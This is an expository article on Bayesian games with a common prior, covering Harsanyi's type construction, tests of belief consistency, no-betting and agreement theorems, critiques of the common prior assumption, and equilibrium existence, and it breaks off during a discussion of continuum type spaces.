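# Bayesian games with a common prior, and how earlier play supplies the prior for later stages

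## What is a Bayesian game with a commonly known distribution of types?

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called players, who hold private information that affects what each of them should do. For example, a bidder at an auction knows what a painting is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to the others. A firm considering entering a market may not know how low the established firm's costs are. A player's *type* represents all of the player's private information that is relevant to the game, and the types come from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player learns its own type and then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new information, to calculate how likely the other players' possible types are.

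The model goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), he complained that game theory had dealt almost entirely with games with complete information, in which every player knows the rules, including what everyone stands to gain or lose. The participants in many economic, political and military conflicts lack this knowledge.

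Players can have complete information without seeing everything. Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, illustrates this with chess and poker. Chess players see the whole board and every move. Poker players cannot see one another's cards, but they know the deck, the rules and the stakes, so their information is complete but imperfect. Information is incomplete when the players do not all know what game they are in, and Morris suggests that this covers almost every economic situation of interest. Harsanyi's idea was to turn such a situation into a game of complete but imperfect information, like poker.

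### Beliefs about beliefs

Harsanyi's example is a price war between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. Firm 1's best price depends on its belief about firm 2's costs, since those costs will influence firm 2's price. Harsanyi calls this belief a first-order expectation. But firm 2's price will also depend on its belief about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 needs a second-order expectation, which is a belief about firm 2's belief. Firm 2 needs a second-order expectation for the same reason, so firm 1 must also form a belief about that, and the sequence continues without end.

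In probabilistic terms, each order of expectations is a probability distribution over the distributions of the order below. The number of expectations grows with the number of players. In a game with ten players, each needs nine first-order expectations and eighty-one second-order ones, even if all of them know their own payoffs. Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory of incomplete information had made so little progress.

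Besides costs, players may be uncertain about the physical results of their actions, how much a player values those results, or which actions a player has available. Harsanyi showed that all of these can be modeled as uncertainty about payoffs. For example, suppose an army does not know whether the enemy has a thousand guns to fire. The model can include firing them among the enemy's actions either way, but make the payoff so low if the guns do not exist that the enemy would never choose it.

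### Types and nature's move

A type in Harsanyi's sense combines a player's private information about their own payoffs with the player's beliefs. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls these "tastes and thoughts". Each type includes a belief about the other players' types, which include beliefs of their own, so the list of types determines the whole regress of beliefs about beliefs without anyone having to write it out.

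Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that, under technical conditions, types can represent every regress that a player might have in mind. They constructed a *universal type space* out of the belief hierarchies themselves. Siniscalchi (2007) explains in *Epistemic Game Theory* that the hierarchies have to be coherent, so a player's second-order belief must imply the same probabilities for the other firm's costs as the first-order belief does. The players must also be certain of one another's coherence, certain of that certainty, and so on. Every hierarchy that meets these requirements is a type in the universal space. Brandenburger and Dekel later gave a more elementary construction in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*.

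Types make the regress manageable, but the players still do not know which game they are in. Harsanyi dealt with this by adding a chance move at the start of the game, in which "nature" draws a type for every player from a joint distribution and each player sees only its own. In the price war, nature makes four draws. Two set the firms' costs and resources, and two set how much each firm learns about its rival. Both firms know the joint distribution of all four draws, but each sees only the two results that concern itself. Firm 1 still does not know firm 2's costs, but they are now the result of an earlier move it did not see, like an opponent's cards in poker. The game therefore has complete but imperfect information. Harsanyi stated explicitly that the new game would also have incomplete information if some players did not know the distribution.

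Battigalli calls the opening lottery a metaphor. The analysis of equilibrium treats the two firms as if they had begun in equal ignorance and then discovered their costs, though nobody supposes that they did. Harsanyi thought it unrealistic for a player to exist, even briefly, before having a type, and he offered a more natural interpretation of the same mathematics. A social process picks the players from populations of possible players, and the distribution describes that process as it would appear to an outside observer who had all the information the players share and none of their private information. In another version, which Harsanyi credits to Reinhard Selten, every type is a separate player. Two players with two types each become four players, all four choose what to do, and a lottery then selects the two whose choices count.

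### The formal definition

With finitely many types, a Bayesian game with a common prior consists of the following:

- a list of players, 1 to n;
- for each player i, a set Tᵢ of possible types and a set Aᵢ of actions;
- for each player i, a payoff function uᵢ(a, t), where a lists everybody's actions and t lists everybody's types;
- a probability distribution p over the lists of types t, called the *common prior*.

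A payoff may also depend on something no player knows, such as next year's demand. Harsanyi averages over such unknowns in advance, so uᵢ is an expected value.

Write t₋ᵢ for the types of all players except i. Once player i has learned its type tᵢ, its *interim belief* about the others is the conditional probability

p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / p(tᵢ),

where p(tᵢ) is the total prior probability of all the lists in which player i has type tᵢ. Game theorists distinguish three points in time. *Ex ante*, nobody has a type yet and the prior is all there is to go on. At the *interim* stage each player knows its own type and no one else's, and this is when the players act. *Ex post*, all the types are in the open.

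The players, the sets, the payoff functions and the prior are all *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Morris quotes Robert Aumann's 1987 claim that "the model itself must be assumed common knowledge" for the analysis to make sense.

A game devised by Ariel Rubinstein shows how demanding a condition common knowledge is. Manea's *Bayesian Games* gives a version in which two players each decide whether to join a venture. A player who stays out gets 0. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability. In good conditions, each player gets 2/5 if both join, while a player who joins alone gets −3/5. In bad conditions, anyone who joins loses. Only player 1 sees the conditions. If they are good, player 1 sends player 2 an e-mail, player 2 confirms receipt, player 1 confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each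 message is lost with probability 1/2.

After a dozen messages, both players know that conditions are good, and each knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but neither will join. In good conditions, joining is worthwhile only if the other player joins with probability at least 3/5. Player 1 stays out when conditions are bad. A player 2 who has received no messages thinks conditions are bad with probability 2/3, and so stays out. A player 1 who has sent one message and had no reply thinks with probability 2/3 that the message never arrived, in which case player 2 is staying out. So player 1 stays out too, and the same reasoning applies after any number of messages. If it were common knowledge that conditions were good, joining together would be stable. A player's type in this game is the number of messages the player has sent or received, so two types can differ in knowledge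 alone.

### A common prior without equal beliefs

It is tempting to think that players with a common prior must believe the same things. They need not. Suppose that each of two players has type H or type L, with these joint probabilities:

| | Player 2 has type H | Player 2 has type L |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 has type H** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Player 1 has type L** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A player of type H believes that the other player has type H with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and a player of type L likewise believes that the other has type L with probability 0.8. The two types therefore hold opposite views about the opponent.

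Now suppose nature draws H for player 1 and L for player 2. Ex ante, both players gave probability 0.4 to the proposition that both have type H. At the interim stage, player 1 gives it 0.8, and player 2, who knows it is false, gives it 0. They differ only because each has learned their own type. If they could show each other their types, the difference would vanish.

The four numbers in this table also determine the entire infinite regress of beliefs. A player 1 of type H thinks player 2 has type H with probability 0.8. Player 2 assigns probability 0.8 to player 1 having type H if player 2 has type H, and 0.2 if player 2 has type L. Player 1 therefore expects this probability to be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.608 at the next order, and the sequence continues down towards 0.5, the prior probability that a player has type H.

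A player's own type tells it something about the opponent's only because the types are correlated. If every cell of the table held 0.25, both types of a player would give probability 0.5 to each of the opponent's types, so everyone would know exactly what everyone else believed about the types. Morris objects to this feature of much applied work. The universal type space lets theorists avoid strong assumptions of common knowledge, but he says economists went straight back to small, simple type spaces, often with independent types, which implicitly bring those assumptions back.

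A common prior puts some limit on disagreement. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) point out in *Bayesian Games* that two players with a common prior can hold different probabilities for the same event, but the difference cannot be common knowledge. In the case just described, player 1 does not know that player 2 puts the probability of two Hs at zero, and thinks it 80 percent likely that player 2 puts it at 0.8.

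Assuming a commonly known distribution is stronger than assuming that each player has a belief. First, it requires a single distribution to yield all the players' beliefs. Suppose player 1, whatever its type, gives probability 0.8 to a match, while player 2, whatever its type, gives it 0.2. Each belief is valid on its own. But any prior that yields player 1's beliefs must give matches a total probability of 0.8, and any prior that yields player 2's must give them 0.2, so no single distribution yields both. Interim beliefs that all come from one distribution are called *Harsanyi-consistent*. Manea's definition of a Bayesian game assigns a belief to every type and treats a common prior as a further property that a game may or may not have.

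The other addition is that the distribution is common knowledge, so anyone can calculate the interim belief of any type of any player, as in the table above. If player 2 cannot tell what each type of player 1 believes, consistent beliefs are of little help in predicting what player 1 will do. Whether real people can be expected to share a prior is a separate and much disputed question.

### Bayesian equilibrium

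A strategy in a Bayesian game specifies, for each of the player's types, an action or a lottery over actions. Write σᵢ(tᵢ) for what player i does when its type is tᵢ, and σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) for what the others do when their types are t₋ᵢ. The strategies form a *Bayesian equilibrium* if, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ,

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(σᵢ(tᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t),

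where both sums run over all the possible types of the other players, and uᵢ stands for an average wherever a strategy calls for a lottery. The left side is what type tᵢ expects from following its strategy and the right side is what it expects from switching to aᵢ. No type of any player gains by changing its own choice.

A player's strategy covers even the types that the player does not have. A firm that knows its costs are low will not need to act on a plan for high costs, but Osborne and Rubinstein explain why its strategy includes one. The firm's rival does not know the firm's costs, so the rival's choice depends on what the firm would do in either case. To anticipate that choice, the firm must consider what the rival expects of a high-cost firm.

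In the ex ante view of the game, which can also be used, each player chooses a complete strategy before nature moves. A player's ex ante payoff is the average of what its types expect, weighted by their probabilities, so a better choice for any type with positive probability raises the average. So when all types have positive probability, the Bayesian equilibria are exactly the *Nash equilibria* of the ex ante game, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Harsanyi established this link in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*. He also found a two-person cooperative game where the ex ante view misleads, because it treats the players as committing themselves before they learn their types, while in a Bayesian game they can do so only afterwards.

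### A one-stage entry game

An entrant is deciding whether to enter a market where an incumbent is the only firm. The incumbent is strong with probability 1/5 and weak with probability 4/5, and both firms know these odds. Only the incumbent knows whether it is strong or weak. If the entrant enters, a strong incumbent does better by fighting, for example by cutting its price, and a weak one does better by accommodating the entrant. The entrant gets 1/2 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, −1/2 if it enters and the incumbent fights, and 0 if it stays out.

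The entrant has only one type, so its interim belief is the prior itself. By entering it expects

4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 × (−1/2) = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3,

which beats 0. In equilibrium the entrant enters, the strong incumbent fights and the weak one accommodates. With a general probability q of a strong incumbent, entry is worth 1/2 − q, so the entrant comes in whenever q is below one half. One time in five it will regret the decision ex post. If it could learn the incumbent's type beforehand it would stay away from strong incumbents and expect 0.4, which makes that knowledge worth 0.1.

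This game also has a Bayesian equilibrium that is not very credible, in which both types of incumbent plan to fight. The entrant then stays out, so the weak incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight, even though it would do better not to fight if the entrant came in. To exclude this equilibrium, a theorist has to require that players choose sensibly even after moves that the equilibrium rules out. This requirement becomes pressing once a game has several stages. A second stage would also change the incumbent's position, since its response to the first entrant could affect what the next one believes.

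In the credible equilibrium, common knowledge of the prior matters little. The entrant needs to know the 1/5, but an incumbent who faces entry can choose well without knowing what the entrant believed. This is not typical. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a dispute in which two players choose simultaneously whether to fight or yield. Player 2 is strong with probability α and knows its own strength; player 1 knows only α. A player who yields gets 0, and one who fights an opponent who yields gets 1. If both fight, the stronger gets 1 and the weaker gets −1. A strong player 2 always fights. Player 1 therefore expects 1 − 2α from fighting, whatever a weak player 2 does, so it fights when α is below one half and yields when α is above it. A weak player 2 wants to do the opposite of player 1. It yields in the first case, and in the second it fights and wins because player 1 yields. So although a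 weak player 2 knows its own strength, it cannot choose well without knowing how likely player 1 thinks it is to be strong.

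## Why should all players start from the same prior?

Bayesian equilibrium can be defined even if the players' beliefs have no common source, so the common prior needs a separate defence. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi recommended using consistent games, which have a common prior, unless there was a special reason to use an inconsistent one. He also extended his theory to inconsistent games.

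Harsanyi also proved that the prior of a consistent game is essentially unique. In the game with types H and L, for example, every type assigns probability 0.8 to the opponent having the same type, and the prior can be recovered from these beliefs. Let x be the prior probability that both players have type H. Player 1 of type H thinks an H opponent is four times as likely as an L opponent, so the probability that player 1 has type H and player 2 has type L must be x/4. By the same reasoning about player 2 of type H, the probability that player 1 has type L and player 2 has type H must also be x/4. Player 1 of type L thinks an L opponent is four times as likely as an H opponent, so the probability that both players have type L must be x. The four probabilities add up to 2.5x and must sum to 1, so x is 0.4, which gives the original table.

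The word "essentially" allows for games that fall into separate pieces. If each player were certain that the other's type matched their own, the prior would put all its weight on both players being H or both being L, but any division of the weight between these two pieces would produce the same beliefs. The players would not need to know the division, because it would be common knowledge which piece they were in.

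### The odds-ratio test

That calculation used only three of the four beliefs. It left out the belief of player 2's type L, but the resulting prior agrees with that belief too. If that belief had been different, there would have been no common prior.

This leads to a simple test for two players with two types each, provided that no type rules out either type of the opponent. Write p(HL) for the prior probability that player 1 has type H and player 2 has type L, and so on. Take the odds that player 1 of type H gives to H against L, and divide them by the odds that player 1 of type L gives:

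[p(HH) / p(HL)] ÷ [p(LH) / p(LL)] = p(HH) p(LL) / [p(HL) p(LH)].

Now do the same for player 2:

[p(HH) / p(LH)] ÷ [p(HL) / p(LL)] = p(HH) p(LL) / [p(HL) p(LH)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so a common prior makes the two players' *odds ratios* equal. Conversely, we can always build a table from three of the four beliefs as above, and if the odds ratios are equal, the fourth belief fits it too. Beliefs are therefore Harsanyi-consistent exactly when the two players' odds ratios are equal.

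In the H/L table, a player of type H assigns odds of 4 to the opponent being H, and a player of type L assigns odds of 1/4, so the ratio of these odds is 16 for both players. Suppose both types of player 2 assign probability 1/2 to each type of player 1, while player 1's beliefs stay the same. Player 2's odds ratio is then 1 and player 1's is still 16, so no common prior exists.

Players' beliefs can differ and still be consistent with a common prior. For example, player 2 can keep the original 0.8 beliefs while player 1 gives an H opponent probability 8/9 when player 1 has type H, and 1/3 when player 1 has type L. Player 1's odds are then 8 and 1/2, so their ratio is again 16. The common prior assigns 8/15 to both players having type H, 4/15 to both having type L, 1/15 to player 1 having H and player 2 having L, and 2/15 to player 1 having L and player 2 having H.

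Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, state a general version of the test, which they trace back to Harsanyi. The test uses routes from one list of types to another, where each step is between two lists that some player cannot tell apart. It takes the ratio of the probabilities that player gives to the two lists at each step, and multiplies the ratios along the route. If such routes connect all the lists in a finite game, and each player gives positive probability to every list compatible with their own type, the game has a common prior exactly when all routes between the same two lists give the same product. When two players each have type H or L, the test compares the route from HH to LL through HL with the route through LH.

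### Differences in information

Aumann (1987) gives the best-known defence of the common prior assumption in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. He holds that people with different information can reasonably hold different probabilities, but people who have always had the same information cannot. Economists often call this the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann repeated it in a later exchange with the economist Faruk Gul, saying that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted in Lederman, 2014, *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*).

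Aumann acknowledged that the common prior was the one part of his model that did not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. That approach rests on Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which derives a person's utilities and probabilities from that person's own preferences. Economists accept that utilities are personal, so Aumann asked why they do not treat probabilities the same way. He answered that utilities express tastes, and it would be silly to speak of an unbiased taste, but probability judgments can be biased. We criticize people for wishful thinking, and we ask experts how likely something is, though we would not ask them what we ought to like.

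This argument supports the idea that some probability judgments are better than others. A common prior requires the stronger claim that a given body of evidence supports only one judgment. Two geologists might both avoid wishful thinking and still draw different conclusions from the same report.

Aumann had a practical argument as well. With a common prior, every difference in belief comes from a difference in information, so an economist can study the effects of information alone. Without one, he thought, the theory predicts too little. He illustrated this with a game in which the column player pays the row player the following amounts:

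| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Center** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee a gain of at least 1 by choosing Top, and the column player can guarantee a loss of at most 1 by choosing Left. Since von Neumann and Morgenstern, game theorists have expected rational players to make these choices. But suppose the row player always chooses Center or Bottom and the column player always chooses Middle or Right. Whichever of these actions each has chosen, the row player thinks the result will be 9 with probability 2/3, and the column player thinks it will be −9 with probability 2/3. Each player then expects to win 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, which is more than the 2 that the safe action would bring, even though one player's gain is the other's loss.

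Defenders of the common prior often claim that without it, any outcome is possible. Hellman rejects this in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, citing earlier work by Morris and by Douglas Bernheim. Even if the claim were true, it would give theorists a reason to like the assumption without giving any reason to think that people satisfy it.

### Bets that everyone wants

The two players in Aumann's example are in effect betting against each other, and bets can be used to test for a common prior. A bet specifies a payment to or from each player for every list of types, and the payments always add up to zero. For a game with finitely many types, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet from which every type of every player expects to gain. Morris proved this in 1994, Yossi Feinberg independently proved it for a wider class of games, and *Common Priors and Separation of Convex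 Sets* (Samet, 1998) proves it in a three-page note.

A common prior rules out such bets. The payments add up to zero for every list of types, so when each player's expected gain is averaged over that player's types using the prior probabilities, the averages also add up to zero. They therefore cannot all be positive.

For the other direction with two players, Samet considers all the priors that would yield player 1's beliefs. These are the weighted averages of the beliefs of player 1's types, and they form a convex set, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Player 2 has a similar set, and a common prior is a point in both. If the sets have no point in common, a flat surface separates them, and the coefficients in its equation are what player 2 pays player 1 in a bet. The expected payment is positive under every prior in player 1's set and negative under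 every prior in player 2's, so both players expect to gain. Samet then extends the argument to any number of players.

Return to the inconsistent beliefs above, where player 1 gives a match probability 0.8 and player 2 gives it 0.5. Let player 2 pay player 1 one unit if there is a match, and let player 1 pay player 2 two units if there is not. Every type of player 1 expects

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4,

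and every type of player 2 expects

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5.

Everyone wants the bet, and everyone knows that everyone wants it. An outsider could charge each player 0.3 to arrange it and keep 0.6 whatever the types turned out to be. Lehrer and Samet (2014), in *Belief consistency and trade consistency*, prove that an outsider can exploit players this way exactly when there is a bet that everyone wants. They also explain that in games with countably infinitely many types, a common prior still rules out every such bet with bounded payments, but the converse fails, because Feinberg found games with no such bet and no common prior.

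### Agreeing to disagree

The same example violates the limit that a common prior places on disagreement. Aumann's 1976 *agreement theorem* shows that if two players share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Suppose it is common knowledge that player 1 gives an event probability 0.8. Then every type of player 1 compatible with what is commonly known must give it 0.8. Averaging over those types, the prior conditioned on what is commonly known also gives the event 0.8. If it is also common knowledge that player 2 gives the event 0.5, the same reasoning shows that this conditional probability is 0.5, but it cannot be both 0.8 and 0.5.

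Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, examined the case for the assumption at length. The objection he thought perhaps the most compelling uses this theorem against the assumption. Apparently rational people disagree in public, and continue to disagree after hearing each other's opinions. If a common prior makes this impossible, the assumption will prevent economists from explaining important features of the world.

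Lederman thinks this objection reaches its conclusion too quickly, because Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge what the prior is, that everyone updates by Bayes' rule, that people who know something know that they know it, and that everyone updates only on truths. Lederman constructs examples in which the players share a prior and update correctly, but one of these facts is not common knowledge, and they agree to disagree. He also points out that Aumann's argument about information supports only the claim that rational people have the same prior, not that they know they do.

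Lederman's point weakens the case against people having common priors, but it does little to help the standard model of a Bayesian game, in which the prior is common knowledge by definition. If two jurors have argued for days and still disagree, a theorist using that model has to say that their opinions are not really common knowledge or that at least one juror is irrational. Lederman finds the first answer more promising.

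### A prior for a stage that never took place

Morris accepts that each player has a prior but questions whether the priors are the same. Other critics doubt that "prior" means anything in many of the situations Harsanyi wanted to describe. In his price war example, nature's draw is only a metaphor, so neither firm held a belief about it beforehand.

Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, see no difficulty with the prior in an example where two firms may each take one soil sample from a tract of land that might contain oil. Both firms know from published experiments how likely oil was to begin with and how likely each sample is for a given amount of oil. Before they took their samples, the firms really were in the same position, and their prior is a belief they held then. But when a theorist constructs the possible types out of beliefs about beliefs, as Mertens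 and Zamir did, the construction supplies only what each type believes given its information, not a prior.

A theorist could try to add one by asking what a player would have believed without any private information. Dekel and Gul use a small example to explain why this question may have no sensible answer. Two people both know that a certain fact is true, but neither knows whether the other knows it. To represent their situation, a model needs four possible states:

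- both people know the fact, which is how things really are;
- only person 1 knows it;
- only person 2 knows it;
- the fact is false.

Both people know that the last state is not the real one. The model includes it only because each person has to consider what the other would think if the other were ignorant.

Aumann's defence was that people with the same information would have the same beliefs. In one example, person 2 knows a fact but is unsure whether person 1 knows it. To have the same information, person 1 would have to know the fact while being unsure whether person 1 knows it. Dekel and Gul conclude that the comparison Aumann's defence depends on makes no sense in this case. They have a related worry that applying Savage's theory would require players to have preferences about what to do in circumstances they already know to be false.

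Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, posed a dilemma for Aumann's claim that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view of the world. On one reading of Aumann's model, the states only represent the players' beliefs about beliefs. The stage before anyone has information is then meaningless, and so are Aumann's assumption and conclusion about what players believe at that stage. On the other reading, the players have actual prior beliefs about all the states, which in Aumann's model include their own future actions. Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian".

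Much of applied economics is unaffected by these criticisms. Dekel and Gul accept that auction theorists can often describe a plausible earlier stage, either one like the oil example or one in which bidders come from a population whose tastes follow a known distribution. The second is close to the interpretation Harsanyi preferred. But Dekel and Gul know of no such story for auctions in which bidders have private valuations but correlated beliefs.

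### The assumption in terms of present beliefs

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, accept that the missing stage is a problem and try to make sense of a common prior without that stage. When everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, a common prior means that everyone has the same beliefs. When beliefs are only partly known, they propose that it should mean the players agree about every aspect of their beliefs that is common knowledge.

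The probability of an event is one such aspect, but considering only probabilities would miss some disagreements. Bonanno and Nehring show this with an example of Gul's. Person 1 knows whether it is raining. Person 2 does not, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Person 1 thinks these two possibilities equally likely, whatever the weather, and all of this is common knowledge. The two people have no commonly known disagreement about the probability of any event, yet they have no common prior, because a common prior would make their odds ratios equal. Person 1's two types both give even odds between the two types of person 2, so their odds ratio is 1. Person 2's types give rain odds of 2/3 and 1, so their odds ratio is 2/3.

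The disagreement concerns an expected value. Imagine an asset whose value depends on the weather and on person 2's belief:

| | Person 2 gives rain 0.4 | Person 2 gives rain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0 | 0.22 |
| **No rain** | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Person 1 expects the asset to be worth 0.11 whether or not it is raining, since (0 + 0.22) / 2 and (0.20 + 0.02) / 2 are both 0.11. Both types of person 2 expect it to be worth 0.12. This difference is common knowledge, so the two agree to disagree.

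Bonanno and Nehring restrict what counts as an aspect of belief. If one person knows the weather and the other does not, it may be common knowledge that one is certain and the other is not, but this is not a disagreement. They therefore require that if two different beliefs share an aspect, any weighted average of the two also has it. This requirement allows probabilities and expected values but excludes degrees of certainty. With this definition, they prove for two players, without referring to an earlier stage, that agreement on every commonly known aspect of belief is equivalent to a weak form of Harsanyi consistency.

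An earlier result of Samet's also tests for a common prior using only present beliefs. Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, describes it and extends it to some infinite games. For any quantity, one sequence starts with player 1's expectation of it, followed by player 2's expectation of that expectation, then player 1's expectation of that, and so on. A second sequence starts with player 2. If there is a common prior, both sequences approach the quantity's expected value under that prior. In the H/L game, for example, the sequence 0.8, 0.68, 0.608 falls toward 0.5. Without a common prior, the two sequences do not approach the same number for at least one quantity. In the inconsistent version of the game, the probability of a match stays at 0.8 when the sequence starts with player 1 and at 0.5 when it starts with player 2.

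The assumption therefore has content even without an earlier stage, but this doesn't give people a reason to satisfy it. Bonanno and Nehring also discuss limits of their version. With three or more players, the matching condition is that there is no bet among them that all would want. Such a bet involves a different quantity for each player, so its absence is harder to describe as agreement. The weak form of consistency also allows a prior that gives probability zero to the players' actual beliefs. Aumann's argument about equilibrium needs a prior that gives the true state positive probability. To obtain one, Bonanno and Nehring have to add that everyone's beliefs are correct and that everyone commonly believes this.

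Asking players about their beliefs may not reveal that they lack a common prior. Lipman (1995) proved in *Approximately Common Priors* that if players' priors differ but give positive probability to the same states, then for any finite order, there is another model with a common prior in which their beliefs are the same up to that order. An interviewer could ask the two players in the inconsistent H/L game about their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on through a thousand levels, and all the answers would fit a common prior in some larger model. The bet that everyone wants does not contradict this, because it must be common knowledge that everyone wants it, which involves infinitely many levels.

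### How rare are consistent beliefs?

Hellman and Samet asked how often beliefs would satisfy the common prior assumption if nothing forced them to. They fixed the possible types and let the beliefs of each type vary. In a finite game with at least two players who each have at least two types, where every combination of types is possible, the beliefs consistent with a common prior are *nowhere dense*. This means that arbitrarily close to any collection of beliefs there is a whole region with no consistent collection in it. Yaw Nyarko had reached a similar conclusion using a different notion of size, showing that the consistent beliefs have measure zero.

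If two players have two types each, their beliefs contain four free numbers, but a prior over the four combinations of types contains only three, because its probabilities must add up to 1. The requirement of equal odds ratios removes the extra free number. With ten types each, the beliefs contain 180 free numbers and the prior only 99.

The result depends on which combinations of types are possible. In a version of Rubinstein's e-mail game that stops after a fixed number of messages, any beliefs are consistent with a common prior. The possible states form a line, and a player can confuse a state only with its neighbors. There is only one direct route between any two states, so the beliefs along one route can't conflict with those along another.

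Hellman and Samet's result implies that beliefs which people formed separately, or reported with small errors, will almost never have an exact common prior. But it is not evidence that real people's beliefs are inconsistent. If all players formed their beliefs from the same data by the same method, those beliefs will be consistent, however rare consistency is among all imaginable beliefs.

Small departures from a common prior may not matter much. Hellman measures how far a game is from having a common prior, and proves that this distance limits how much all the players can commonly expect to gain from a bet of a given size. Suppose that player 1 assigns probability 0.8 to a match and player 2 assigns it 0.79. If player 2 pays player 1 1 unit on a match and receives 3.88 units on a mismatch, both expect to gain, but only by about 0.024 each.

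### What an actual earlier stage changes

Much of the dispute about what the prior means disappears when players actually went through a stage before they had their present information. The prior is then what they believed at that stage, as it was for the two firms before they took their soil samples. Dekel and Gul's objection does not apply, and nobody needs to imagine how a player would have thought without knowledge the player has always had.

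Morris's question remains, because the players may have disagreed at the earlier stage as well. Suppose that before any drilling, one firm thought oil four times as likely as no oil, and the other thought the two equally likely. Both firms then see the same soil test result, which they agree is three times as likely if there is oil as if there is none. Bayes' rule multiplies each firm's odds by three, giving 12 to 1 for the first firm and 3 to 1 for the second, so the first firm's odds are still four times the second's. More tests could make the firms' priors for later stages nearly equal by bringing their probabilities of oil both close to 1 or both close to 0, but no finite number of tests that the firms interpret in the same way will remove the factor of four.

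If the firms had begun with the same odds and agreed on how likely the soil test result was in each case, they would have the same odds after the test and could use these as their common prior for the next stage. If they observe a rival's move instead of a test result, they must agree on what each type of the rival would have done.

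## Does a one-stage Bayesian game always have an equilibrium?

A Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions always has a Bayesian equilibrium, whether or not the players share a prior. With infinitely many types it may have none, even if there is a common prior and each player has only two actions.

### A separate player for every type

Harsanyi proved the finite result, using John Nash's theorem that every finite game of complete information has an equilibrium if the players may use lotteries over actions. Jacobovic and Solan (2024), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, give the argument in a few lines. It uses the version of the game that Harsanyi credited to Selten, in which every type is a separate player:

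1. Replace each player with one agent for each type.
2. Give the agent for type tᵢ of player i the actions Aᵢ. The agent's payoff is what that type expects, Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(a, t), where the sum runs over the other players' types and a lists the action of agent tᵢ and those of the agents for t₋ᵢ.
3. The agents now play a finite game of complete information. By Nash's theorem there is a lottery for each agent such that no agent gains by changing its own.
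4. Let player i use the lottery of agent tᵢ whenever player i has type tᵢ. No agent gains by changing, so no type does, which is the definition of a Bayesian equilibrium.

The beliefs pᵢ enter only in the second step, separately for each type, so they need not come from a common prior. The inconsistent beliefs from the H/L example illustrate this. Player 1 thinks the types match with probability 0.8, and player 2 thinks they match with probability 0.5. Each player chooses X or Y. Player 1 wins one unit if the actions are the same, and player 2 wins one unit if they differ. In one equilibrium, both players choose X with type H and Y with type L. Player 1 then expects to win with probability 0.8, and switching would lower this to 0.2. Player 2 expects to win with probability 0.5 either way. The players' expected winnings add up to 1.3, although only one unit is ever paid out.

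Nash's theorem rests on a fixed-point argument that can fail when there are infinitely many types. The argument matches each list of lotteries, one for each agent, with the agents' best replies to it. The possible lists form a closed, bounded and convex set. The best replies to a given list also form a convex set, since a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the lotteries, so if a sequence of lists converges, a limit of best replies to those lists is a best reply to the limiting list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a list that is a best reply to itself.

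### What changes with a continuum of types

Economic models often let prices, costs or valuations take any value in an interval. Hellman quotes Roger Myerson's textbook advice that examples with infinite type sets are often easier to analyze than those with large finite ones. A strategy is then a function from infinitely many types to lotteries over actions, and it must be *measurable*, which means roughly that the set of types using any given action has a well-defined probability. Otherwise, the other players could not calculate what to expect. Below, "equilibrium" means an equilibrium in measurable strategies unless stated otherwise.

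The point at which players evaluate their strategies also matters. A Nash equilibrium of the ex ante game, called an *ex ante equilibrium* or sometimes a Harsanyi equilibrium, may no longer be a Bayesian equilibrium, because types with total probability zero can choose badly without affecting the player's average payoff. This hardly matters for exact equilibria, because, as Hellman notes, Robert Simon proved that a game with an exact ex ante equilibrium also has an exact Bayesian one.

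The difference is substantial for approximate equilibria. In a Bayesian ε-equilibrium no type can gain more than ε, while in an ex ante ε-equilibrium no player can gain more than ε on average. If one of a player's thousand equally likely types could gain 10 units and the rest could gain nothing, the average gain would be 0.01.

To see how the fixed-point argument can fail, suppose that a player's type is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the nth strategy of a sequence, the player chooses X if the nth binary digit of the number is 0 and Y if it is 1. As n grows, the choices alternate over ever smaller intervals of types, and no subsequence converges to a fixed action for each type. The strategies do converge in a weaker sense, based on averages over types. In any interval of types, the share choosing X approaches one half, so the limit is a strategy in which every type tosses a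 fair coin.

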